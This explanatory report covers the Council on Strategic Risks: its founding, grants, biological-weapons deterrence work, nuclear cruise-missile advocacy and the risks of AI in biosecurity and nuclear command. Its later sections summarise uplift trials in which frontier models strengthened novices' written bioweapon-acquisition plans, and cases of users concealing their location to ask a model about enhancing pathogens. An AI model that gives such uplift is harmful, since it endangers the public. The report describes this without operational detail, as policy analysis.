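# The Council on Strategic Risks: its work on AI, biological weapons and nuclear weapons

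## How the council was founded, how it is organised and who pays for it

The Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) is a nonprofit security policy institute in Washington, D.C. Its staff and fellows study dangers that could threaten whole societies, recommend policies to governments, and train people early in their security careers. They began with climate change, then added nuclear and biological weapons, and recently started working on artificial intelligence (AI). The organisation is fairly small and spent about $5.3 million in 2023.

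Much of the council's work concerns strategic weapons, chiefly nuclear and biological ones, whose use could change the outcome of a war or determine whether a state survives. Discussions of AI and these weapons also use the terms NC3 and uplift. NC3, or nuclear command, control and communications, is the system of people, sensors, links and procedures that warns a country's leaders of an attack and carries their orders to its nuclear forces. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task, such as making a dangerous pathogen, with an AI system than with other resources alone.

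### From a climate centre to a council

Francesco Femia and Caitlin Werrell founded the Center for Climate and Security (CCS) in 2010, according to its *About* page. They wanted defence and foreign ministries to plan for a changing climate, and climate policymakers to think about conflict. Werrell (2021) described a broader motive in *Note from CCS and CSR Co-Founder on Ten Years*. She and Femia wanted to work on threats that were "under-appreciated, under-estimated and under-resourced", starting with climate change. When they set up the Council on Strategic Risks (CSR), they added nuclear and biological threats, ecological disruption and ethnonationalism. Werrell credited the nuclear part to their mentor, Janne Nolan.

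CSR was founded in 2017 and became the parent institution of CCS. ProPublica's *Council On Strategic Risks*, a database entry drawn from the organisation's tax returns, starts in 2018. That year CSR took in $755,018 and spent about half of it. Femia and Werrell were joint chief executives, paid $50,000 each.

Some of CSR's nuclear work began before CSR was founded. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, paid for a Working Group on Climate, Nuclear, and Security Affairs at another nonprofit, the Sustainable Markets Foundation, and later gave CSR a grant to continue the project. Climate and nuclear security overlap most obviously in nuclear power, which many countries want in order to cut emissions but which raises questions about safety and weapons proliferation.

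Janne Nolan "played a major role in founding CSR in 2017", her colleagues wrote in the Center for Climate and Security's *A Tribute to Dr. Janne E. Nolan* (2019). They added that the Nuclear Security Working Group, a non-partisan network she founded and chaired for many years, had inspired much of CSR's work. Nolan also held senior staff posts in the State Department and the Senate, chaired a White House advisory board on arms and technology policy, and wrote seven books. The best known is *Guardians of the Arsenal*, on the politics of American nuclear strategy. She died in the last week of June 2019, according to Good Authority's *Janne Nolan has died* (2019).

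The weapons unit took her name within about six months, after having at least two others. The Nuclear Security Working Group's *Ms. Caitlin Werrell*, a biography from Werrell's time as chief executive, calls it the Center on Nuclear Risks, apparently the earliest name. The July 2019 tribute calls it the Center on Strategic Weapons, which explains the initials "csw" in web links from that year. By January 2020 it was the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons. The first change probably mattered more to the unit's work, because "strategic weapons", unlike "nuclear risks", can include biological weapons.

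### Three units and a change at the top

CCS is the oldest of CSR's three units. Its staff publish research, run exercises for policymakers, and manage several professional networks, including the International Military Council on Climate and Security. Its old website became an archive in August 2025, and new material now appears on CSR's site.

The Nolan Center deals with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Andy Weber, a senior fellow, is the best-known figure in CSR's work against biological weapons. That work includes a fellowship programme. The third unit, the Converging Risks Lab, works on risks that span several fields and runs CSR's fellowship on AI and national security.

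Werrell explained the reasoning for such a unit in her note. She argued that threats "converge" and "cascade": a hotter climate strains food and water supplies, people leave their homes, conflict follows, and nationalist politicians exploit the result. Officials who handle each problem separately risk half-solving all of them and creating new ones. This is a reasonable argument for bringing climate, nuclear and biological specialists together. But donors mostly fund one subject at a time, and MacArthur's grant for a climate-nuclear project is one of the few to CSR that deliberately cross fields.

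Christine Parthemore, a founding board member who already directed the Nolan Center, became chief executive in January 2020. The Center for Climate and Security's *Christine Parthemore Chosen as New CEO of the Council on Strategic Risks* (2020) describes her earlier job as senior adviser to the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, whose office managed more than $3 billion a year. There she worked for several years on the effort that led to the removal and destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. Femia and Werrell moved to running research. Werrell gave up day-to-day leadership in February 2021 but stayed on as a senior adviser. Femia was still research director in 2023.

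Mallory Stewart is now CSR's chief executive, according to *Mallory Stewart*, a biography from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), where she is also a senior fellow. She joined CSR as executive vice president, the title given in an earlier biography, Sandia National Laboratories' *Mallory Stewart*. Parthemore had previously been chief executive for at least four years. Stewart was Assistant Secretary of State for arms control, deterrence and stability from April 2022 to January 2025, and before that she ran arms control and nonproliferation policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. Both women built their careers in government work on weapons of mass destruction, whereas the founders came from climate policy.

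### The grants

The largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025. It has recommended six grants to CSR, all from its programme on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Open Philanthropy only advises on grants, and other bodies, often the foundation Good Ventures, pay them. The table lists these alongside grants from MacArthur and from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, another old foundation with a long interest in nuclear policy. Carnegie's list of its awards, *Council on Strategic Risks*, gives purposes and dates but no sums.

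| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | March 2020 | $410,000 | Fellows, research and workshops on preventing biological weapons |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2020 | $2,050,000 over two years | A larger fellowship, more research, a new policy programme |
| Open Philanthropy | September 2022 | $2,898,350 over two years | Biosecurity fellowships and policy |
| Open Philanthropy | May 2023 | $326,500 | Biosecurity fellowships |
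| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | 2024 | $141,222 | A biosecurity fellowship |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2024 | $6,530,000 over three years | Biosecurity fellowships, policy and general operations |
| MacArthur Foundation | 2018 to 2021 | $998,592 in three grants | Nuclear energy policy, nuclear-armed cruise missiles, the climate-nuclear working group |
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | September 2020 | No sum listed | The future of arms control (20 months) |
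| Carnegie Corporation of New York | December 2025 | No sum listed | Keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit (12 months) |

Open Philanthropy's six grants total $12,356,072. The second seems to have more than doubled after Open Philanthropy first announced it. An earlier version of the grant's description lists $880,000, and a later page on the funder's site lists $2,050,000, with a note that the amount changed in January 2023.

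Open Philanthropy's six grants to CSR total $12.4 million, spread over most of a decade. The four made from 2020 to 2023 come to $5.7 million, or roughly 37 percent of the revenue of about $15.3 million that CSR reported for those years. The share is approximate because a grant may be paid in a different year from the one in which it is dated. The three-year grant of November 2024 averages nearly $2.2 million a year, which would have covered about two fifths of CSR's spending in 2023. It is also the first of the six whose stated purposes include general operations, so some of it can go on rent, accounts and salaries outside biosecurity.

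Multi-year grants make CSR's annual results uneven, because an American charity generally books a gift with no conditions attached as revenue in the year the donor promises it, even if the cash arrives over several years. CSR ran surpluses of $1.1 million in 2020, $2.2 million in 2021 and $1.6 million in 2022, then a deficit of $1.5 million in 2023. The deficit is less alarming given that CSR was awarded a $2.9 million grant in 2022 that was meant to last two years. It still had net assets of $4.1 million at the end of 2023. Its spending had grown roughly fourteenfold since 2018, and nearly two thirds of it went on pay. To sustain these costs, CSR depends on donors renewing their grants, this donor most of all.

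Smaller donors mainly fund the council's climate work. Grantable's *The Council on Strategic Risks*, a profile compiled from grantmakers' tax filings, lists $2.4 million from eleven funders between 2020 and 2025. The V. Kann Rasmussen Foundation gave $825,000 for a project on ecological security, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, gave $440,000. Two organisations named after the late senator Henry M. Jackson gave a combined $250,000, most of it for CCS. The Arsenault family gave $100,000 under the heading "prevent nuclear weapons systems", one of the few gifts for weapons work. The profile also lists $600,000 from MacArthur to CSR in 2022 and 2023. These payments may well be instalments of an award already in the table, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

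Open Philanthropy is CSR's largest known donor. It has also for years been the largest institutional funder of effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how money and careers can do the most good. Grantable's list of CSR's donors omits Open Philanthropy, which leaves V. Kann Rasmussen as the biggest donor on it. A similar omission may explain the incorrect claim on one wiki that CSR has no funders linked to effective altruism.

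### AI work, and who pays for it

CSR does work on AI, though the same wiki also wrongly says it does none. *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*, a call for applicants reposted by the jobs site MyCVCreator, describes a partnership between the Converging Risks Lab and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. They call it the "AGI and National Security Convergence Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. CSR also works with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab on a research fellowship that pairs AI specialists with nuclear specialists.

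The public record so far supports only a partnership between FLI and CSR, and it is unclear whether FLI pays CSR for its part. A payment would be unsurprising, because FLI funds work of this kind. In 2024 it gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group in Washington, for an 18-month project on AI and global risks, including nuclear and biological ones, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). None of the projects in the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* resembles the one with CSR, but FLI presents that page as a selection, and it made many of its awards that year through separate competitions.

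FLI has a declared position on how dangerous advanced AI is, so readers of CSR's work on the subject would want to know if FLI had paid for it. Open Philanthropy's grants raise a milder version of the same question about CSR's biosecurity work. Open Philanthropy's staff chose the field and the purposes of the grants, and CSR's staff reviewed the funder's public description of the first two before it was published. This is ordinary practice between a foundation and a grantee, and hardly evidence that anyone dictated conclusions.

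### Is it non-partisan?

The published complaint about CSR's donors comes from InfluenceWatch, a website that the conservative Capital Research Center runs to track the funding of advocacy groups. It concerns CCS rather than CSR's work on AI or biosecurity. InfluenceWatch says the centre "professes to be nonpartisan" but has received significant money from left-of-centre foundations, including Mertz Gilmore, Compton and the David Rockefeller Fund. It adds that several of the centre's senior people held posts under Democratic presidents and that the centre's policy proposals take a left-leaning view of global warming.

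CSR describes itself as non-partisan throughout its publications, and it can cite its board members' backgrounds in support. Sherri Goodman, who chairs the main board, was the Pentagon's senior official for environmental security. That board has also included retired officers, among them Army Brigadier General Bob Barnes and Navy Rear Admirals Ann Phillips and David Titley. CSR's advisory board has included Lieutenant General Arlen Jameson, once second in command of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Cavallo (2021) interviewed several of the civilian directors for *This Month, Meet the CSR Women Making History*. Between them, they have worked at the Justice Department, the Interior Department and the National Security Council.

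A retired admiral on the board is good evidence that CSR knows the military and is listened to there, but weaker evidence of political balance. Several of the most prominent civilians served Democratic presidents: Goodman under Clinton, the former director Alice Hill under Obama, and Stewart under Biden. Some later climate grants would also fit InfluenceWatch's argument. The Environmental Defense Fund listed its $100,000 grant for 2020 under "Political Affairs", and in 2022 the Breakthrough Energy Foundation gave $50,000 for "Nat'l security voices for clean energy".

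Whether InfluenceWatch's criticism is fair depends largely on what "non-partisan" means. American law bars charities like CSR from campaigning for or against candidates, and InfluenceWatch does not accuse CSR of doing so. If the word means having donors from across the political spectrum, the criticism has some merit for the climate work but much less for the weapons work. InfluenceWatch relied on web pages it read in January 2020, two months before Open Philanthropy's first grant, and its entry does not mention biological weapons.

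## The programme to end biological weapons, and what AI changes

Andy Weber came to CSR after about thirty years in government, much of it spent helping other countries get rid of their weapons. From May 2009 to October 2014, he was President Obama's Assistant Secretary of Defense in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Parthemore worked in the same office. Weber then coordinated the US part of the international response to Ebola.

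Weber worked in the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, when the Pentagon was paying to secure and dismantle weapons there under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Andy Weber on rendering bioweapons obsolete*, interviewed him about it for a careers podcast. While he was a diplomat in Kazakhstan, his car mechanic asked if he wanted to buy uranium. The tip led to a warehouse holding more than 600 kilograms of weapons-grade material, which the United States eventually removed. At Stepnogorsk, also in Kazakhstan, he worked on closing an anthrax factory designed to produce 300 tonnes of agent in about eight months of mobilisation. The engineers who had built the factory dismantled it under contract to the Pentagon, then asked to dismantle another building.

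Weber calls the Soviet biological weapons programme the greatest Western intelligence failure of the Cold War. By his account, it employed 40,000 or 50,000 scientists and engineers, and it grew after Moscow joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Western governments began to learn its true size only when a scientist defected in 1989. This history helps explain why Weber, who still supports the treaty, also wants a defence that works even when someone cheats.

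### The workshop of August 2019

CSR calls its programme "Making Bioweapons Obsolete". That was also the title of a one-day workshop it held on 27 August 2019 with Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory for national security research. *Making Bioweapons Obsolete* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2019) lists 33 participants, including ten from Sandia and three from CSR. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the gene-editing method CRISPR, gave opening remarks on technology. Robert Kadlec, then the health department's senior official for emergency preparedness, led the session on defences. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy also attended, about seven months before Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSR. He later investigated the second grant.

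The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organisers did not seek consensus. Most of the ideas in their summary therefore came from unnamed participants, and only the closing recommendations are the organisers' own.

Much of the discussion turned on who might attack. The summary contrasts terrorists with "peer competitors", meaning rival powers such as China or Russia.

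| | Terrorist group | Rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Mass casualties | Military or strategic advantage |
| Appeal of biological weapons | Mass destruction | Stealth, and an uncertain response from the victim |
| Scale of attack | Large | Small enough to stay below the victim's red lines |
| Technical level | Simple to modest | Sophisticated |
| What might deter it | A plausible defence | Policies, red lines, norms and a plausible defence |
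| Main protection | Stockpiled medicines, rapid mass treatment | Attribution tools, new medical countermeasures, detection of unfamiliar agents |

A plausible defence is the only deterrent in both columns, because a terrorist group has little that a government can threaten in return. Participants also doubted that real attackers would fit neatly into one column. A state might use a proxy or disguise an attack as a natural outbreak, while also spreading false stories about vaccines. One participant suggested that a slow biological attack might kill large numbers of people without provoking much public outcry, as synthetic opioids do in the United States.

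The group thought laboratories could easily obtain gene-editing technology, but that limited knowledge of what to edit restricted its use. They expected AI to play a large part in biotechnology. Many were excited about using it to develop medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostics), especially drugs that work against many viruses or bacteria. Others suggested using it to tell a natural outbreak from a deliberate one. Both uses need a lot of data, and many participants wanted American companies and agencies to share more of it, though nobody had settled who would keep it secure.

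Participants gave manufacturing as much attention as science. A vaccine design is of little use in a country that can't produce it, and several of the factories the government had paid for to make countermeasures such as influenza vaccine had since closed or passed to foreign owners. Participants suggested plants that normally do commercial or experimental work and switch to countermeasures in an emergency.

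The participants also discussed a "moonshot", a single national goal that would attract money and bring agencies and companies together, but the idea still had little detail. The organisers recommended a more diverse community, a better communication strategy, and teams to develop the details. They also wanted the next workshop to concentrate on man-made threats, because discussion of natural disease tends to draw attention away from them. But in his 2021 interview, during the COVID-19 pandemic, Weber promoted the same defences as a way to end natural pandemics too. That argument makes the spending easier to justify, but it also encourages the shift towards natural disease that the organisers had complained about.

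### How denial is meant to deter

Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, rather than by threatening punishment. Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, start from the attacker's aim of causing mass damage. In their strategy, laboratories routinely sequence genetic material from patients and wastewater, and software picks out dangerous or unfamiliar organisms to give early warning. Tests, protective equipment and medicines follow quickly, so far fewer people fall ill. If adversaries can see all this working, they should conclude that an attack would be futile. The Pentagon's existing, narrower aim was to keep its forces fighting after an attack.

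Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker values success at 100 units and puts the downside of trying, including the risk of being caught, at 10. The expected gain is 100 × p − 10, where p is the chance of success. At p = 0.6 the attacker expects to gain 50. If better defences cut p to 0.05, the attacker expects to lose 5. Trying brings an expected loss whenever p is below 0.1, so defences can deter the attacker without being perfect. But halving the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3 would not be enough, because the attacker would still expect to gain 20.

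The attacker's own estimate of p is what matters, so Parthemore and Weber want defences to be visible. They cite Able Response, a series of exercises that the United States and South Korea held from 2011 to 2015, partly to make North Korea doubt the value of an attack. They also cite the response to COVID-19 as evidence that the technology works. South Korea developed a test in two weeks, and one American vaccine candidate went to clinical trials in just over a month. They admit that the American response as a whole was poor and blame it largely on politics. But an adversary may not care whether a defence fails for technical or political reasons.

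They also want denial to replace the threat of nuclear retaliation for a biological attack. Parthemore (2021), in *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons*, urged the government to adopt this policy formally. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* reaches a similar position because attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) is difficult, and a government can't credibly threaten an attacker it may never identify.

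Some participants in the 2019 workshop had already cautioned that perpetrators may not make such calculations, or may strike in desperation whether or not the weapon is useful. In the example, such people gain something from the attempt itself, so lowering p does little to deter them. Participants also disagreed about whether deterrence requires attribution. Some thought a fast, effective response could deter attacks without it, while others thought it essential, especially against states and their proxies.

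The arithmetic partly supports the second group. If defences only reduce p to 0.2, the attacker still has an expected gain of 10. A one-in-five chance of being identified, with a punishment of 100, subtracts 20 and turns that gain into an expected loss of 10. So even unreliable attribution can make up for a mediocre defence, at least against a state with something to lose.

Two weeks after Parthemore and Weber's article, Mauroni (2021), in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, asked in the same magazine whether deterrence was an option at all. The American government has since moved towards deterrence. Kadlec, who now holds Weber's old Pentagon post under a new name, gave the keynote at the launch of a framework for deterring biological weapons in March 2026, according to Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*. Kadlec's attendance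 at the 2019 workshop shows that CSR had access to him, but not that it changed his mind. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, a commentary that refers to the new framework, call denial a cornerstone of defence but insufficient by itself, partly because states can hide weapons work inside legitimate science.

### The fellowships

CSR also trains people for this field. Its Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons Programs pays early- and mid-career professionals to do independent policy research for up to a year without moving to Washington, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities*. Its shorter programme, the Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp, is for people with at least ten years' experience. *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)*, a machine-written listing, describes an online course equivalent to a condensed college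 semester, followed by two and a half days in person. CSR gives priority to citizens of NATO countries and the alliance's four Indo-Pacific partners.

The fellowship produced a paper in December 2020 on common misconceptions about biological weapons, and Weber has recommended it as "outstanding". The paper disputes the belief that such weapons are too irrational or too risky for governments to want, according to a summary that a reader made with an early version of the AI model Claude. Countries have sought them to deter and intimidate, and have accepted the danger of accidents. Officials have sometimes kept programmes going for bureaucratic reasons, without all their national leaders knowing.

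Anjali Gopal, a former CSR fellow, was working on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness as a research scientist at MIT by 2023, and co-wrote *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal and Bradshaw, 2023). Her earlier work on detecting new pandemics through wastewater and genetic sequencing is close to the early warning that Weber wants. She also held a fellowship at Johns Hopkins, so CSR can claim at most part of the credit for her career.

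### What Weber has said about AI

In a written Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023, Weber said AI was increasing the biological threat in at least two ways. It gives more people access to "recipes", as the internet did, and it could help sophisticated actors engineer enhanced pathogens. He said he would "not be at all surprised" to find AI involved if a man-made biological catastrophe happened within 15 years, but he gave no probability.

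As evidence for the danger from less skilled attackers, he said that for thirty years some terrorist groups had wanted biological weapons, but either the authorities stopped them or they weren't very capable. If a lack of skill was the obstacle, an AI system that supplies it is dangerous. The argument is sound, but it depends on which skills were missing, because an AI system can explain a procedure far more easily than it can give someone the hands-on skill to carry it out.

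Weber praised AI companies for building guardrails, and most of his other proposals would apply with or without AI. He wanted a much larger and more visible biodefence effort, cheaper masks and protective suits, security training for life scientists, and stronger international oversight. He complained that the Pentagon spent less than 0.2 percent of its budget on chemical and biological defence.

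Two years earlier, he and Parthemore had mentioned AI only as an aid to genetic sequencing and early warning. Participants at the 2019 workshop mostly discussed how AI could help defenders, but the organisers warned that biotechnology combined with AI "can create risks that we have not encountered before".

### What the evidence supports

Weber's two worries match a distinction that specialists still use. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported from an expert roundtable that general-purpose language models can make biological knowledge available to more people, while specialised design tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do. These two claims rest on different kinds of evidence.

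The best evidence on less skilled people comes from controlled uplift trials. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) summarises trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to a frontier model wrote significantly stronger plans. The paper also says that a gap, apparently the one between these people and experts, closed "in mere months" over successive models.

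This supports Weber's point about recipes, and suggests that guardrails soon go out of date. But the trials assessed written plans. Someone with a better plan would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work, avoid detection and carry out an attack. Participants in 2019 noted that the means of delivering biological weapons might not advance as fast as the tools for making them, and improving the written advice doesn't obviously change that.

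*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude how to enhance pathogens or toxins. Hiding one's country is weak evidence of malice, since people also do it to use services unavailable where they live. But the cases show that Anthropic can detect at least some suspicious requests.

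Scientists have now used AI to produce novel viruses, the kind of development Weber could only predict in 2023. Their work shows what trained researchers can do, but it is poor evidence about amateurs. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building a layered system of defence before AI-enabled weapons become "undeniably advanced".

In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain that hypothetical AI-enabled weapons dominate the headlines while Russia is using the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military is rethinking biological warfare. This complaint about priorities applies less to CSR than to some others, because most of what Weber proposes would also help against older threats.

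### Would AI lead states to new weapons programmes?

Glenn Cross and Seth Carus (2025) see little reason at present to expect recent scientific advances to start an arms race. They examined known programmes and the intentions behind them, and rejected the claim that scientific advances are the main reason states develop biological weapons. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes their article as an answer to "alarmist interpretations" of the danger from states.

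Weber's history of the Soviet programme fits their argument fairly well. By his account, the Soviet Union expanded its work because it saw military value in the weapons and knew that the United States had given them up. The technology of the time was rudimentary by today's standards. Their argument counts against one part of the 2019 summary, which listed advances in technology as the first of three reasons for a growing threat. It counts less against Weber's warning that existing programmes, such as North Korea's, could take advantage of better tools. It concerns states, so it doesn't address his worry about terrorists.

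Past programmes may also be a poor guide if the weapons change. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argued that speculative future weapons could change states' incentives by letting them harm an enemy without endangering their own people. It considered non-state actors the more pressing concern, and thought scientists would have to overcome several technical obstacles before states had such weapons.

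AI could also matter through what governments believe about their rivals. A government that believes its rival has gained an advantage might start a programme of its own, even if the belief is wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) raises this possibility in its title, "Perception, Not Capability, May Drive AI-Bioweapons Risks". Visible defences could calm such fears, although a rival may suspect that a large defensive programme hides an offensive one.

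### If attack and defence both speed up

Weber hoped in 2021 that countries would soon have a countermeasure to a new pathogen within "days — or a month at the most". Moderna had a prototype COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but discovery, testing and approval took about 11 months in all. AI can speed up design, which was already quick, but it probably does less for human trials, which attackers don't have to run. Attackers have slow physical steps of their own, though, so it isn't obvious which side gains more from AI.

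AI could also weaken early warning. DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a system able to model what disease surveillance can detect could help an adversary deceive it.

In the earlier example, an attacker with a 5 percent chance of success and a cost of 10 was deterred. If AI cuts the cost to 4, the attacker has an expected gain of 1 against the same defence, and deterrence fails. AI may also increase the number of people who try. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23 percent with five attempts and 64 percent with twenty.

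The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, concluded in August 2026 that as these capabilities spread, denial and punishment are both "increasingly insufficient". That is a reason to add measures that reduce the number of attempts, such as guardrails on AI models and police work. It is a weaker reason to spend less on defence, because vaccines and masks save lives even when they fail to deter an attack. Masks and suits also don't have to be redesigned for each new pathogen. Weber called physical protection the best defence until medical countermeasures arrive.

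Denial also depends on government funding. In 2021 Parthemore and Weber protested that President Biden's first defence budget had cut the Pentagon's main programme for reducing biological threats abroad by nearly 45 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration had cut biodefence staff. An official called the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety "clear and ongoing", but did not address the newspaper's questions about the staffing changes.

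## Nuclear weapons and AI in command and control

### Cruise missiles that could carry either warhead

In October 2015, a year after leaving the Pentagon, Weber co-wrote a public appeal with William Perry, President Clinton's former defence secretary, asking President Obama to cancel a new nuclear-capable cruise missile. The Air Force planned to buy about 1,000 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Overkill* (2015), and the two men hoped that cancelling the purchase could lead to a global ban. In *The ambiguity challenge*, Parthemore (2017) called for a multilateral agreement on such missiles. She warned that the new model would probably have abilities its predecessor lacked, and that putting it on a stealth bomber might worry adversaries further. The MacArthur Foundation later paid for CSR's experts to go to The Hague and argue to officials from NATO countries that these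 weapons should be eliminated.

Cruise missiles pose a problem because a nuclear one looks almost exactly like a conventional one, and even their owners can mix them up. In 2007, Americans mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a B-52 bomber and flew them across the country, and nobody noticed for 36 hours, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Russia is Proving Why Nuclear-Tipped Cruise Missiles Are a Very Bad Idea*.

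An adversary has much less information. If it mistakes an incoming conventional missile for a nuclear one, it may retaliate with nuclear weapons before the missile lands. Only the United States and Russia can respond that fast, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020), a Washington think tank. Mistakes before launch could involve other countries too. A government might see its enemy moving conventional missiles and think a nuclear strike was coming, or bomb a depot that it believed held conventional missiles and destroy nuclear ones. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the danger before launch is probably greater, although the danger after launch gets more attention.

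If every nuclear power gave up nuclear cruise missiles, other countries could assume that any cruise missile was conventional. But a ban would be hard to verify because the nuclear and conventional versions look so alike. Frank Kendall, then a senior Pentagon official, defended the new missile, saying that bombers armed with it would give a president flexible options in an extreme crisis.

So far the campaign has failed in Washington. According to New America's *Future Proofing U.S. Nuclear Policy*, the United States is now moving towards a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines as well. In *The Nuclear Force of Necessity*, Peters and Glickman (2026) don't expect it until the 2030s and want the military to convert existing systems in the meantime. At a Cato Institute conference in June 2026, Stewart, CSR's chief executive, was more cautious than Weber had been. She supported keeping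 the existing arsenal safe and effective, but wanted more debate about the cost to conventional forces before the country commits to new types of nuclear weapon.

### From ranking the risks to checking satellites

In September 2020, CSR began a broader project on the future of arms control. Its staff set out to work with experts inside and outside government to agree on which delivery systems and deterrence practices were most dangerous, and then on practical steps to reduce those risks. The Carnegie Corporation, which funded the project, warned in its project description that there might be no nuclear arms control agreements left by 2021. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, remained in force until February 2026.

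CSR had already published one way of ranking the risks in a January 2019 paper by John Gower, a retired British rear admiral who had been a senior adviser on his country's nuclear policy. An updated version from that October, *Improving Nuclear Strategic Stability Through a Responsibility-Based Approach* (Gower, 2019), proposed judging every weapon and policy by whether it lowers the risk that a conflict starts with nuclear weapons or escalates to them. Gower disputed that ambiguity and a wide range of weapons make deterrence more stable. Under his plan, states would first eliminate the weapons most suited to fighting a nuclear war. Each would later keep only one type of strategic system, hard to destroy and under political control, before giving up nuclear weapons entirely.

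Andrew Facini, CSR's communications director and a senior fellow at the Nolan Center, works on American nuclear policy and Chinese nuclear doctrine, according to Lawfare's *Andrew Facini* page. He, Parthemore and Moulton published *Investing in the Future of Nuclear Deterrence* in 2025.

CSR's newest nuclear project, begun in December 2025, is about how to verify that satellites carry no nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to put nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for checking that they comply. CSR and two partners, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Secure World Foundation, planned a series of meetings on the problem. They are bringing together diplomats, scientists, satellite companies and verification specialists, and will make recommendations to governments and UN officials.

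Stewart dealt with this problem in government. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which Russia denied, and she worked to win support for a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the treaty. She told the Cato audience that countries now have the technology to verify much of what they couldn't check when they negotiated the treaty about 60 years ago. She also wanted satellites hardened against attack, a sensible precaution because Russia denies developing the weapon and so would have little reason to help verify it.

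### What CSR has said about AI in nuclear command

CSR has said little publicly about AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The clearest statement is in Gower's paper. In the October 2019 version, he named machine learning and AI as "possible accelerating complicators" in the nuclear domain. He also proposed an agreement to protect strategic sensors and command systems from attack and from "entanglement with emerging technology" that could lead to misinterpretation. Gower was an independent consultant, so publishing his paper shows CSR's interest in his ideas rather than an official position.

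Stewart said more about this before she joined CSR. Kimball and Giacomo (2024) interviewed her for *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* when she was an assistant secretary of state. She promoted a political declaration on military AI, which 54 countries had endorsed, and said she hoped governments would take steps to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. She also warned against designing an AI system for one setting and using it unchanged in another. These were the Biden administration's views. At the Cato conference, where she spoke as CSR's chief executive, she repeatedly called for better crisis communications but didn't mention AI in nuclear command.

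### Where AI could enter

AI could be used at several points before anyone gives a launch order. In early warning, it could look for missiles in satellite and radar data. Analysts could use it to search intelligence for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack, and planners could use it to choose targets or predict how a rival would respond. During a crisis, it could summarise this information for a president and suggest options. In theory, it could also send the launch order itself.

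Most specialists worry more about the earlier steps. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) warns that commanders under pressure who get a list of options from an algorithm may overlook more creative ones. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that current systems could amplify people's blind spots, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information. An error early in the chain may also be hard to spot later, because the summary a president reads may leave out that a radar return was uncertain.

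### Why most alarms are false

Real nuclear attacks are extremely rare, so even a very accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system gives one verdict a day. It detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Suppose also that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. The chance that an alarm is real is then

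(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 percent. Over 100,000 days, the system would raise about 100 false alarms and probably one true one. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that would be a big improvement, but about ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

A second sensor helps much more, as long as it fails for different reasons. If an independent system with the original error rates also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1 percent to about 91 percent. AI could weaken this safeguard because developers have no examples of real nuclear attacks and must train their systems on simulated data, a problem that the political scientist Michael Horowitz discussed on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026). Two systems trained on similar simulations might make the same mistake at the same time, so their agreement would be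 weak evidence of a real attack.

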